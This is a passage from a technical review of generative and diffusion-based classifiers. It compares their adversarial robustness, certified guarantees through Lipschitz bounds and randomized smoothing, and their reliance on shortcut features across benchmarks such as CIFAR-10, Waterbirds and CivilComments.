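To avoid running the network once per class, Chen and colleagues changed its last layer to predict the noise for all ten classes at once. With ordinary training, this network classified only 60% of clean images correctly because its predictions for the different classes were nearly identical. Yet it generated images about as well as the original model and had almost the same denoising loss. This illustrates in practice Fetaya and colleagues' earlier point that likelihood training only weakly rewards a model for using labels. Chen and colleagues solved the problem by training the new network to match the original model's prediction for every class. The resulting network made the robust diffusion classifier about seven times faster but lowered its robust accuracy from 80.07% to 75.67%.

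### Adversarial training for generative classifiers

Generative classifiers can also be trained on attacked images. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) trained one network for each CIFAR-10 class to distinguish clean images of that class from attacked images of the other classes. Yin interprets each network's output as an unnormalised log-density of the images in its class and chooses the class with the highest output. When attacks could change an image by a total distance of up to 0.5, this classifier was 72.27% accurate, compared with 70.17% for an adversarially trained discriminative network of similar overall size. It was less accurate on clean images, at 88.12% compared with 90.83%.

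The generative classifier's lead grew as the attacker was allowed to make larger changes, although the classifier had trained on smaller changes than the discriminative network. But the attack on it only raised the score of a wrong class without trying to lower the score of the right one, so a stronger attack might remove a lead of two points.

### Diffusion models and discriminative networks in 2026

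Discriminative networks have also improved, partly because diffusion models supply them with extra training images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report 72.03% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, and 95.13% accuracy on clean images. This is the highest result in their comparison of adversarially trained networks, but it may not be the record, because they leave out the results of a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues on scaling adversarial training. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, their best network had 56.42% robust accuracy.

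These figures are 3.6 points below the robust diffusion classifier's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 and twice the plain diffusion classifier's. They are more reliable, because an adversarially trained network makes the same prediction every time and AutoAttack can use its exact gradients. The robust diffusion classifier relies on both randomness and optimisation at test time, and the benchmark RobustBench excludes defences that rely on either because adaptive attacks frequently break them.

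The network with 72.03% robust accuracy used a diffusion model in two ways. It trained on 50 million generated images, and it learned to imitate the diffusion model's internal features. During training, the diffusion model received a slightly noisy version of each image, while the classifier received an attacked version. An additional term in the training objective pushed the classifier's features toward those of the diffusion model. Without this term, robust accuracy was 71.31%. The gain was small on CIFAR-10, but it appeared with every architecture and dataset that Huang and colleagues tried. The diffusion model is used only during training, so it adds no computation at prediction time.

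Another approach takes less compute because it skips adversarial training. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) kept a diffusion model fixed and trained a small classifier on its features. They report up to 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. However, the same classifier's accuracy was only 39% under PGD, a simpler attack that should be weaker. This suggests that random noise in the features had interfered with AutoAttack. When Huang and colleagues re-tested a version with a reported accuracy of 46.0% and averaged the attack over several noise draws, its accuracy fell to 17.3%.

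With the noise fixed, diffusion features still withstood small changes better than an ordinary network did, but they needed adversarial training to compete at larger ones. The features therefore seem mildly robust, which is consistent with the plain diffusion classifier's result.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether exposure to noise could explain the benefit. They trained the same kind of network to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, then trained the final classifier to imitate its features. In a smaller training set-up, diffusion features had raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%, while features from the noisy-image classifier lowered it to 62.62%. Exposure to noise alone therefore did not explain why learning to denoise helped the final classifier, which was itself discriminative.

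## Guarantees proved for diffusion classifiers

An attack test shows only that the attacks tried did not work. GBZ and DiffPure both did well in their first tests and badly in later ones. Within a certified radius, no later attack can succeed, because the proof also covers changes that current attacks would not find. The radius is a lower limit, so the classifier may withstand larger changes than the proof covers.

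*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the group that developed the robust diffusion classifier, proves two such guarantees. The first is for the plain diffusion classifier and covers only tiny changes to the image. The second covers larger changes, but only for a modified classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image.

### From a gap in scores to a radius

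A function's Lipschitz constant L limits how fast its output can change. If the input moves by a distance d, the output changes by at most L · d. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.8 and "dog", the runner-up, 0.1, and both scores have L = 0.5. An attacker who moves the image by d can at best lower the "cat" score to 0.8 − 0.5d and raise the "dog" score to 0.1 + 0.5d. These are equal at d = 0.7, so no smaller change can make "dog" win. In general, with a top score p_A and a runner-up score p_B,

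certified radius = (p_A − p_B) / (2L)

Schott and colleagues' guarantee for digits follows the same reasoning with L = 1. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves that the 2 in the formula becomes √2 if L limits the change in all the scores taken together.

Neither the gap nor the constant determines the radius alone, since halving every score halves both and leaves the radius the same. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to have small constants, points out that a standard network may have a large gap that disappears after a very small change to the input.

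### The bound for the plain diffusion classifier

A neural network's output can change sharply when its input changes slightly, so its Lipschitz constant is hard to bound. Averaging the network's error over Gaussian noise makes a bound easier to obtain. When an image changes slightly, the distribution of noisy images around it shifts but still overlaps almost completely with the original distribution. The average error therefore cannot change much, however irregular the network is, provided that the error on any single noisy image is bounded. Chen and colleagues bound this error by restricting the network's output to valid pixel values.

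For an image with D pixel values, noise levels with standard deviations σ(t) and weights w(t), they prove that

L ≤ 1/(2√2) · (√(2/π) + 2/√D) · average of w(t)/σ(t)

More noise makes the clouds overlap more, which lowers the bound. Image size affects the bound only through the term 2/√D, which shrinks as D grows, so the bound does not get worse for larger images. For CIFAR-10 this term is 0.04, compared with 0.80 for √(2/π).

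However, the radii are very small. The bound can never certify a radius above about 0.39, which Chen and colleagues obtain in the most favourable case, with p_A = 1 and p_B = 0. The average radius was only 0.0002 with the original weights and 0.009 with equal weights. It reached 0.156 only after they gave zero weight to every noise level with σ of 0.5 or less. Even that corresponds to changing each value in a CIFAR-10 image by less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They warn that shifting weight to noisier images may make the classifier less robust in practice, although it makes a larger radius easier to prove.

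The bound is probably very loose. A maximum radius of 0.39 corresponds to an L of about 1.3, while the steepest gradient Chen and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 was below 0.02. But a search for steep gradients, like a search for attacks, may miss the worst case.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives larger radii because it takes account of how decisive the vote is for each image. The user adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and chooses the most common answer. Suppose the classifier picks the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the winner of the vote stays the same within the radius

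R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. If σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

In the proof, the arrangement of classes that would help the attacker most is a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog", at right angles to the attacker's change. If 10% of the noisy copies fall on the "dog" side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. The attacker must move the image all the way to the boundary to tie the vote. Any other arrangement with the same 10% requires at least as large a change. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

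p_A cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, so it is estimated cautiously from 100,000 noisy copies of the input, with a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is too large. Even if every copy gets the same label, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 2.5σ with 1,000.

Adding more noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, using a diffusion denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, the system certified 57.0% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1. With σ = 1, it certified 32.2% at radius 0.5 and 19.3% at radius 1.

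They then let a second smoothed network choose the noise level for each image, and used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the guarantee still holds. After fine-tuning, this system certified 45.3% at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2. A fixed σ of 0.5 certified 49.5% at radius 0.5 but nothing at radius 2.

### Scoring the noisy image itself

Smoothing requires a classifier that is accurate on noisy images, and standard pretrained networks are not (*Denoised Smoothing*, 2020). Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, while *Denoised Smoothing* puts a denoiser in front of an existing network. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 without training anything new.

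Chen and colleagues object that the discriminative network limits how well this approach can work. Their noised diffusion classifier instead estimates the probability of the noisy image under each class and applies Bayes' rule. The plain diffusion classifier cannot do this because it compares each reconstruction with the clean image, which is unavailable here. The main version of the new method works as follows:

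1. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image from the noisy one, without a class label.
2. Add more noise to the noisy image to reach a higher noise level.
3. For each class, let the model estimate the clean image from this noisier version, with the class as the description.
4. Measure the squared distance between each of these estimates and the one from step 1.
5. Repeat at other noise levels and choose the class with the smallest weighted total.

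Smoothing then repeats the whole procedure for thousands of noisy copies of the original image.

A second version avoids the approximation in step 1 and follows the ELBO for noisy images more closely, but it performed worse. With 100 noise levels, it certified 77.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 and 35.7% at radius 0.75, compared with 80.7% and 50.8% for the main version. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to its weights, for which they could not derive the best values. Weights also have a large effect on the plain diffusion classifier, which was 44.5% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images with the ELBO weights and 94.9% with the weights from the model's training.

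The smoothing guarantee holds for any classifier, so these departures from the ELBO do not invalidate it. Poor estimates of p(x|y) can lower p_A and shrink the radius, but they cannot make the certificate false. Smoothing also suits a generative model because the user knows exactly what noise was added, as in the earlier example of correcting a Gaussian model without retraining it.

### Results on CIFAR-10

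The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value. All five methods use randomized smoothing. DensePure, by Xiao and colleagues, denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote on the results. The network in the fourth row comes from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025). It is discriminative, but it first learns similar representations for versions of an image at neighbouring noise levels.

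| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 70.6% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 38.8% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Network of Lei and colleagues | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Noised diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

The noised diffusion classifier's clean accuracy was 91.2% at the noise level used for its first three results. The fourth result required more noise, which lowered clean accuracy to 77.3%.

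Chen and colleagues emphasise that the noised diffusion classifier beat DensePure by 5.6, 6.1 and 4.1 points at the first three radii. The lead is more impressive because DensePure's classifier had also learned from ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs. But the ensemble, which used no extra data, was only 2.1 points behind the noised diffusion classifier at radius 0.75 and slightly ahead at radius 1. With 512 test images, 2.1 points is about 11 images, well within the margin of error. The noised diffusion classifier was also at a disadvantage, since it used 10,000 noisy copies per image and most of its competitors used 100,000.

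Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of scoring the noisy image directly. Chen and colleagues used the same diffusion model as a denoiser in front of a discriminative WideResNet. This combination certified 76.6%, 59.8% and 41.0% at the first three radii, and the noised diffusion classifier certified 5.6, 10.9 and 13.5 percentage points more.

This gain appeared only when the generative model scored the noisy image directly, so Bayes' rule alone does not explain it. Denoising the image with DiffPure and then applying a plain diffusion classifier gave certified accuracy of 68.8% at radius 0.25 and 41.2% at radius 0.75, no better overall than with the WideResNet.

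### ImageNet and the cost of a certificate

For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels because they had no suitable class-conditional diffusion model for larger ones. Using 1,000 noisy copies of each image, their classifier certified 46.3% of images at radius 0.25 and 32.8% at radius 1. Carlini and colleagues' method certified 37.5% at radius 0.25, and DensePure certified 18.6% at radius 1.

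For these comparisons, Chen and colleagues retrained the competing methods for small images, with a ResNet-50 and no extra data. Under these conditions, the method of Carlini and colleagues certified 30.7% at radius 0.5, far below the 71% they had reported with stronger pretrained models. Resolution also matters because larger images remain recognisable under more noise, as Cohen and colleagues explain. The experiment therefore does not show that a noised diffusion classifier would beat the best methods on full-size photographs.

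Lei and colleagues' biggest network certified 64.0% of larger ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5 and 51.2% at radius 1. In their own tests, the denoise-first method of Carlini and colleagues certified 61.0% and 41.4%. The discriminative network took 1 minute 41 seconds to certify one photograph. The noised diffusion classifier, on different hardware, took about 100,000 seconds (more than a day) for a 64 × 64 image, even after discarding unlikely classes early. Chen and colleagues accept that this slowness makes their method mainly of theoretical interest.

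### One Gaussian per class

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for a much simpler generative classifier. A pretrained encoder turns each image into features, and the classifier fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. A formula gives the smallest change in the features that could alter the prediction. The encoder's Lipschitz constant then converts the size of that change into a radius for the image.

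They report 84.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1, with 90.1% clean accuracy. However, they estimate the encoder's constant around each image instead of proving a limit on it. If the encoder is steeper somewhere than estimated, the true radius is smaller than the reported one, so these figures are not guarantees in the same sense as those in the table. The encoder was also adversarially trained, which probably accounts for some of the robustness.

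Their theory assumes that the features closely follow the fitted Gaussians. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is ε, certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2), or 10 percentage points for ε = 0.02. This is consistent with Fetaya and colleagues' example of the ball and the shell, where an attacker could fool the classifier even on inputs drawn from its own model, so its certified accuracy would have been low even at ε = 0.

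### Where the guarantee comes from

The Lipschitz bound and the smoothing theorem both rely on averaging over Gaussian noise, and neither requires a good model of images. The Lipschitz bound would hold even for an untrained diffusion network with restricted outputs, though the gap between its class scores would be close to zero. Smoothing works equally well with discriminative networks, which account for four of the five rows in the table.

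The generative model helps by raising accuracy on noisy copies. At σ = 0.25, raising p_A from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the radius from 0.32 to 0.58. The CIFAR-10 results are good evidence that a diffusion model can provide such an increase without training on attacked images, at least for small radii.

The larger certificates apply only to the voting classifier, so they cannot settle the doubts about the robust diffusion classifier's results. Chen and colleagues still recommend the plain diffusion classifier in practice. They expect it to be more robust than the noised versions because it can also use nearly clean images, but they can prove much less about it.

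### Changes outside the radius

These radii measure the total distance between two images. Within a radius of 1, according to Cohen and colleagues, an attacker can change one pixel by 255 steps of brightness, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. The main attack tests on CIFAR-10 allowed distances of up to 1.74, more than any radius in the table. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences are often either much slower to make a prediction or less robust to actual attacks than adversarially trained networks.

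An attacker may also be able to stop the classifier from answering without changing the winner of the vote. The classifier abstains when the vote is too close to call from a limited number of copies, and Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can make it abstain often.

Blur, fog and snow usually move an image much further than any certified radius. Even brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range moves it by about 5.5. A smoothed classifier may still recognise the brighter image, but none of these certificates guarantees that it will.

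## Matched simulations and shortcut benchmarks

Most of the classifiers compared so far differ in several ways, such as training data, resolution and exposure to noise. A simulation can hold all of these fixed. The researcher chooses how many features are irrelevant and how often a misleading shortcut feature matches the correct label, and can calculate what a perfect classifier would do. Irrelevant features are a form of noise, and a classifier that depends on a shortcut fails when something damages or reverses that shortcut. The irrelevant features in these simulations are just as noisy in training as in testing, which is not true of the noise in most corruption tests.

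Li, Kumar and Pathak report that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, but Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative vs Discriminative?* that generative classifiers often rely on shortcuts more than discriminative ones do. Kasa also led the 2025 study of noisy text.

### Five benchmarks with shortcuts

Li, Kumar and Pathak trained diffusion classifiers on four image benchmarks and an autoregressive classifier on one text benchmark. In Waterbirds, water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land, and the hard cases are the exceptions. CelebA is the blond-hair test described earlier. Camelyon tests classifiers on tissue slides from a hospital not seen in training, and FMoW tests them on satellite images from a different period than the training images. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and mentions of religion, race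 or sexuality can act as shortcuts.

The table gives accuracy on a standard test, which resembles the training data, and on a hard test. The hard test score is accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon and worst-group accuracy for the other benchmarks. The ordinary networks are ResNets for images and a transformer encoder for text. The "best discriminative" column gives the best result among these networks and three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

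| Benchmark | Standard, ordinary | Standard, generative | Hard, ordinary | Hard, best discriminative | Hard, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

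The generative classifiers had the best hard score every time, but their lead ranged from half a point on CelebA to 46.5 points on Waterbirds.

Li, Kumar and Pathak plotted hard accuracy against standard accuracy and found that the generative classifiers for Waterbirds and FMoW lay on the same trend line as the discriminative ones. The generative classifiers' effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it, was therefore about zero. Their largest lead came from being better at the task overall and is not evidence of a special resistance to shortcuts.

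The generative classifiers lay above the line on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon, where the results were noisy. They also lay slightly above it on Living-17 and clearly above it on Entity-30. The discriminative results for these last two benchmarks came from an earlier paper. The points for each diffusion classifier come from successive stages of a single training run, so the plots don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

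Li, Kumar and Pathak tested several other explanations. Their diffusion networks had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon. The diffusion models also used images compressed by an encoder trained on outside data. Replacing the encoder with a simple compression fitted to each benchmark's own images lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7% but improved results on CelebA and Camelyon. Outside data may therefore explain part of the Waterbirds result, but not the overall pattern. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet helped it on CelebA but did not give it the diffusion models' effective robustness.

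### One useful feature among a thousand

To find out when a generative classifier should win, Li, Kumar and Pathak simulated two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature is Gaussian, with the label as its mean and a standard deviation of 0.15. It is enough to classify almost every input correctly.
- The shortcut has a fixed size B. Its sign matches the label in 90% of cases and is wrong in the rest.
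- The other 1,024 features are pure noise, with mean 0 and variance 0.36.

The experiment compared linear discriminant analysis with logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, across 25 random seeds. Both methods were about equally accurate on the standard test. But with as few as 16 training examples, linear discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut and did equally well whether the shortcut was right or wrong. Logistic regression kept relying on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples.

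The noise features probably explain the difference. Together they give each example a random pattern with a length of about √(1,024 × 0.36) ≈ 19, while the core feature has a size of about 1. Logistic regression can use the shortcut to fit nine tenths of the training examples and fit the exceptions by memorising their noise patterns. It did put more weight on the noise features than linear discriminant analysis did. So in this case irrelevant features harmed the discriminative classifier more than the generative one. Fan and Fan's theorem does not settle which of the two they harm more.

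Linear discriminant analysis requires the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix, which does not exist when there are fewer examples than features. The software has to work around this, and the workaround may affect how much weight the classifier gives the shortcut, which makes the small-sample result harder to interpret.

Li, Kumar and Pathak then fixed the training set at 32 examples and varied the size of the shortcut and the variance of the noise. The table shows which method was more accurate.

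| Conditions | Standard test | Shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| Moderate noise and a strong enough shortcut | Logistic regression | Linear discriminant analysis |
| Strong noise | Linear discriminant analysis | Linear discriminant analysis |

They match Waterbirds and FMoW to the last row and CelebA and CivilComments to the middle one. They made these matches after the fact, since nobody knows how to measure the size of a shortcut in a photograph on the table's scale.

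The ranking also depended on the core feature's standard deviation. When this rose from 0.15 to 0.6, linear discriminant analysis did consistently worse than logistic regression on both tests. Li, Kumar and Pathak infer that generative classifiers rely more on features that consistently agree with the label, whether or not people want them to use those features.

### What a perfect model does with a shortcut

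A calculation for unlimited data explains this preference. A feature's evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A typical core value of 1 provides evidence of 2/0.15² ≈ 89 when the standard deviation is 0.15, but only 2/0.6² ≈ 5.6 when it is 0.6. The shortcut always provides log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. This is negligible next to 89, but when the typical core evidence is only 5.6, the shortcut can change the answer on examples where the core feature is ambiguous.

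Linear discriminant analysis assigns the shortcut an evidence strength of 4.4, twice the correct amount, because it models the shortcut's two possible values, +B and −B, with a single bell curve. The next table shows the resulting accuracy when the core feature has a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Rule | Shortcut correct | Shortcut misleads | Average, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
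| Exact p(x\|y) | 99.0% | 84.3% | 97.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.9% | 63.1% | 96.2% |

A perfect generative classifier uses the shortcut too, because the shortcut raises its average accuracy. Logistic regression would learn the same rule given enough data. Linear discriminant analysis does worse because its model of the shortcut is wrong.

Noise in the core feature increases its variance. Correcting a generative classifier for that noise, as in the earlier two-feature example, would therefore make the classifier depend more on the shortcut. The correction improves accuracy as long as the shortcut remains as reliable as it was in training.

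Sometimes the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested such a case with coloured digits in *Chroma-VAE*. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit predicted the label 75% of the time. The colour predicted it 90% of the time in training and 10% in the hard test. An ordinary network was 87.8% accurate on the standard test and 17.8% on the hard one. A variational autoencoder with a classifier attached scored 89.0% and 13.2%.

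That classifier was pseudo-generative, but Yang and colleagues report that class-conditional models did just as badly. Even an exact model would have failed, because the colour provides evidence of log 9 and the digit only log 3. Bayes' rule therefore always gives the class that the colour indicates, which yields 90% accuracy on the standard test and 10% on the hard one.

Yang and colleagues avoided the shortcut by splitting the autoencoder's hidden variables into two groups and attaching the first classifier to only one of them. Because the colour was simple and predictive, it ended up mostly in that group, while the other group held the rest of the image. A second classifier, trained on the other group alone, scored 72.5% and 72.4%. On chest X-rays from two sources, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. The method also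 relies on the simplest predictive feature being the one to discard.

Synthetic medical images offer a more realistic test in which the shortcut is still known. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* describes a tool that makes brain scans by deforming an average brain. One local deformation represents disease, another represents the bias, and a change in overall shape makes each simulated person different. The user decides which images contain each effect, and the deformations follow patterns of variation in real scans. Stanley, Forkert and Wilms (2025) used synthetic brain images to investigate whether a diffusion classifier avoids shortcuts. Kasa and colleagues cite this study as one source of the growing belief that generative classifiers avoid them. Stanley, Forkert and Wilms call their work an initial investigation, and results from one kind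 of synthetic scan may not apply to other images.

### A density network that collapsed

Kasa and colleagues argue that comparing linear discriminant analysis with logistic regression is unfair. Linear discriminant analysis has an exact formula that suits Gaussian data, while logistic regression has to find its weights step by step and may stop at a poor solution. They therefore compared two neural networks that learn by gradient descent.

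The discriminative classifier was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that outputs a probability for each label. The generative classifier was MADE, which predicts each feature from the label and the preceding features. Each prediction is a Gaussian with its own mean and variance. With two noise features, the MLP had 17,410 parameters and MADE had 18,440.

| | Li, Kumar and Pathak | Kasa and colleagues |
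|---|---|---|
| Generative model | Linear discriminant analysis | MADE |
| Discriminative model | Logistic regression | MLP |
| Fitting | Formula against gradient descent | Gradient descent for both |
| Noise features | About 1,000 | 2 to 64 |
| Shortcut matches label | 90% | 90% |
| Shortcut values | Two fixed values | Two overlapping Gaussians |
| Random seeds | 25 | 5 |

The MLP was more accurate than MADE at every training set size, both overall and on the worst group. As Kasa and colleagues added noise features, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the MLP's fell only a little. They argue that this happens because a generative model must account for every feature, including the irrelevant ones, and therefore misclassifies cases that differ from the majority.

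The first half of this explanation cannot fully account for the collapse, because irrelevant features cancel when the likelihoods are exact. MADE could have represented these noise features exactly, since they were independent Gaussians, so the collapse must come from how the network was fitted. It was also much larger than ordinary estimation errors would produce. In the earlier calculation, 100 noise features lowered a simple generative classifier's accuracy by only about eight points, and MADE had at most 64 of them.

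MADE's flexibility and the rule for stopping training may both have contributed. MADE can make the mean of each noise feature depend on the label and on all earlier features, so it can learn many relationships that exist only by chance. Kasa and colleagues also stopped training when accuracy on separate validation data had not improved for 50 passes. Since using the label raises the likelihood only slightly, as Fetaya and colleagues explained, MADE may learn about the noise for many passes without classifying any better. Training could then stop before MADE has learned the core feature. Consistent with this, MADE's accuracy hardly changed when the core feature became more informative, although an accurate generative model would have improved.

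Kasa and colleagues rule out a lack of capacity in MADE, since with 64 noise features it had 42,372 parameters and the MLP had 25,346. But the extra parameters also made MADE more prone to overfitting, and the two networks were no longer closely matched with that many noise features.

MADE also had a disadvantage that more data could not remove. Within each class, the shortcut's distribution has two humps, a large one on the expected side and a small one on the other. The exact likelihood ratio for any value of the shortcut is therefore at most 0.9/0.1 = 9. MADE fits one Gaussian to both humps, so an extreme value can produce a ratio far above 9. Linear discriminant analysis has the same flaw, but Li, Kumar and Pathak's core feature was usually reliable enough to outweigh it. The MLP has no such restriction and can learn the correct limit. MADE's use of a single Gaussian may be why additional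 data did not fully eliminate its reliance on the shortcut.

The hard test removed the shortcut altogether. A user who knew this could have summed over the shortcut's possible values, as naive Bayes does for a missing word. Without that step, the test measures how well a generative classifier performs with no information about what changed.

Kasa and colleagues repeated the comparison with transformers and again found that the discriminative model had higher worst-group accuracy, so the result does not depend on one architecture. But the generative transformer also predicted a single Gaussian for each feature, so it had the same difficulty with the shortcut. The experiments show that a flexible generative model can be much worse than a discriminative one of similar size, but not that learning p(x|y) makes this unavoidable.

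### Rewritten film reviews

Kasa and colleagues also created a shortcut in text. They used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite short film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English without changing the opinion. In the strongest version, 90% of positive training reviews used slang and 90% of negative ones were Shakespearean. The test reviews had random styles, so the worst-performing group was probably one whose style conflicted with the opinion.

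When the link between style and opinion was strongest, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT, a discriminative encoder, and close to zero for a generative classifier built from GPT-2, an autoregressive language model. The gap widened steadily as the link strengthened. Kasa and colleagues report overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, but this probably refers to reviews that kept the training pattern. If the four combinations of style and opinion are equally common, a model that gets every review in one of them wrong cannot exceed 75%.

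GPT-2 also had lower worst-group accuracy when the styles were evenly divided and carried no information about the opinion, so part of its deficit does not come from the shortcut. The widening gap is better evidence, but Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in how they classify.

Their explanation is that reviews with an unusual combination of style and opinion get a low likelihood. A low likelihood does not by itself cause an error, because the classifier compares the review's likelihood under each label. In an exact model, the style would again favour one label by a factor of at most 9, however many Shakespearean words the review contained, because the first few would reveal the style and the rest would not change the factor.

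A trained model may not get this right. If it wrongly adds 0.2 to the difference in log-likelihood for each of 30 words, the total error is 6, which favours the wrong label by a factor of about 400. Errors add up in the same way when naive Bayes double-counts related words. A style that affects nearly every word can cause many of these small errors in a generative text classifier, whereas a clear opinion may depend on only a few words.

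### Two results on CivilComments

Both studies used CivilComments and compared autoregressive models that differ only in whether the label comes before or after the text. The table shows the results of Li, Kumar and Pathak and those of Kasa and colleagues for their large models, which had about 120 million parameters and no pretraining. Li, Kumar and Pathak gave their three autoregressive models the same architecture and size.

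| Study | Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Kumar and Pathak | Discriminative encoder | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Li, Kumar and Pathak | Autoregressive, trained only to predict the label | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Li, Kumar and Pathak | Label last (pseudo-generative) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Li, Kumar and Pathak | Label first (generative) | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues | BERT (discriminative) | 91.9% | 42.2% |
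| Kasa and colleagues | GPT-2, label last (pseudo-generative) | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| Kasa and colleagues | GPT-2, label first (generative) | 90.0% | 36.7% |

Moving the label from the end to the start raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points in the first study and lowered it by 17 in the second. The overall accuracies suggest that the results conflict because the two generative models differ, perhaps mainly in how readily they call a comment toxic. Li, Kumar and Pathak's generative model was about 12 points less accurate overall than their pseudo-generative one, while in the other study the difference was only about 2 points.

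The smallest generative model that Kasa and colleagues trained had 88.6% overall accuracy, a weighted F1 of 0.833 and a worst-group accuracy of zero. A classifier that labels every comment harmless gets exactly these scores when 88.6% of the comments are harmless. A model that always gives the same answer is not using a demographic shortcut, though Kasa and colleagues treat the zero as a complete failure on the hardest demographic group. Their smallest masked model, which is pseudo-generative, had the same three scores.

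About 11.4% of the comments must therefore be toxic. If the share is similar in Li, Kumar and Pathak's test, missed toxic comments can explain at most about 11.4 percentage points of their generative model's error rate of about 20.2%. The model must then have wrongly flagged at least 8.8% of all comments as toxic, which is more than their pseudo-generative model's total error rate of 8.3%.

The likely cause is the missing prior. Li, Kumar and Pathak describe their text classifier as choosing the label that makes the text most probable, without accounting for how rare toxic comments are. Leaving out the prior multiplies the odds in favour of "toxic" by 88.6/11.4, or nearly eight. This should raise accuracy on toxic comments and lower it on harmless ones, whether or not the model has learned to ignore mentions of particular groups. Kasa and colleagues also describe their rule as assuming equally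 common labels, but their formula includes the label's probability, which may have restored the prior.

A discriminative model can make a similar adjustment if the user lowers the probability at which it flags a comment. Sampling both classes equally in training has a related effect. One of Li, Kumar and Pathak's discriminative methods did this and reached 58.1% worst-group accuracy and 90.1% overall accuracy. This removed more than half of the generative model's lead over the ordinary encoder, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

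Li, Kumar and Pathak also tested their explanation more directly by measuring how strongly each training example would still change the model. For the discriminative model, this effect soon vanished on the majority of comments, which the shortcut could explain, and later shrank on the minority too. For the generative model, it remained similar in both groups and even grew slightly. This confirms that the generative model kept learning, but not that it was learning about toxicity, because, as they note, a generative model can always make a given text more probable, for example by predicting words unrelated to the label.

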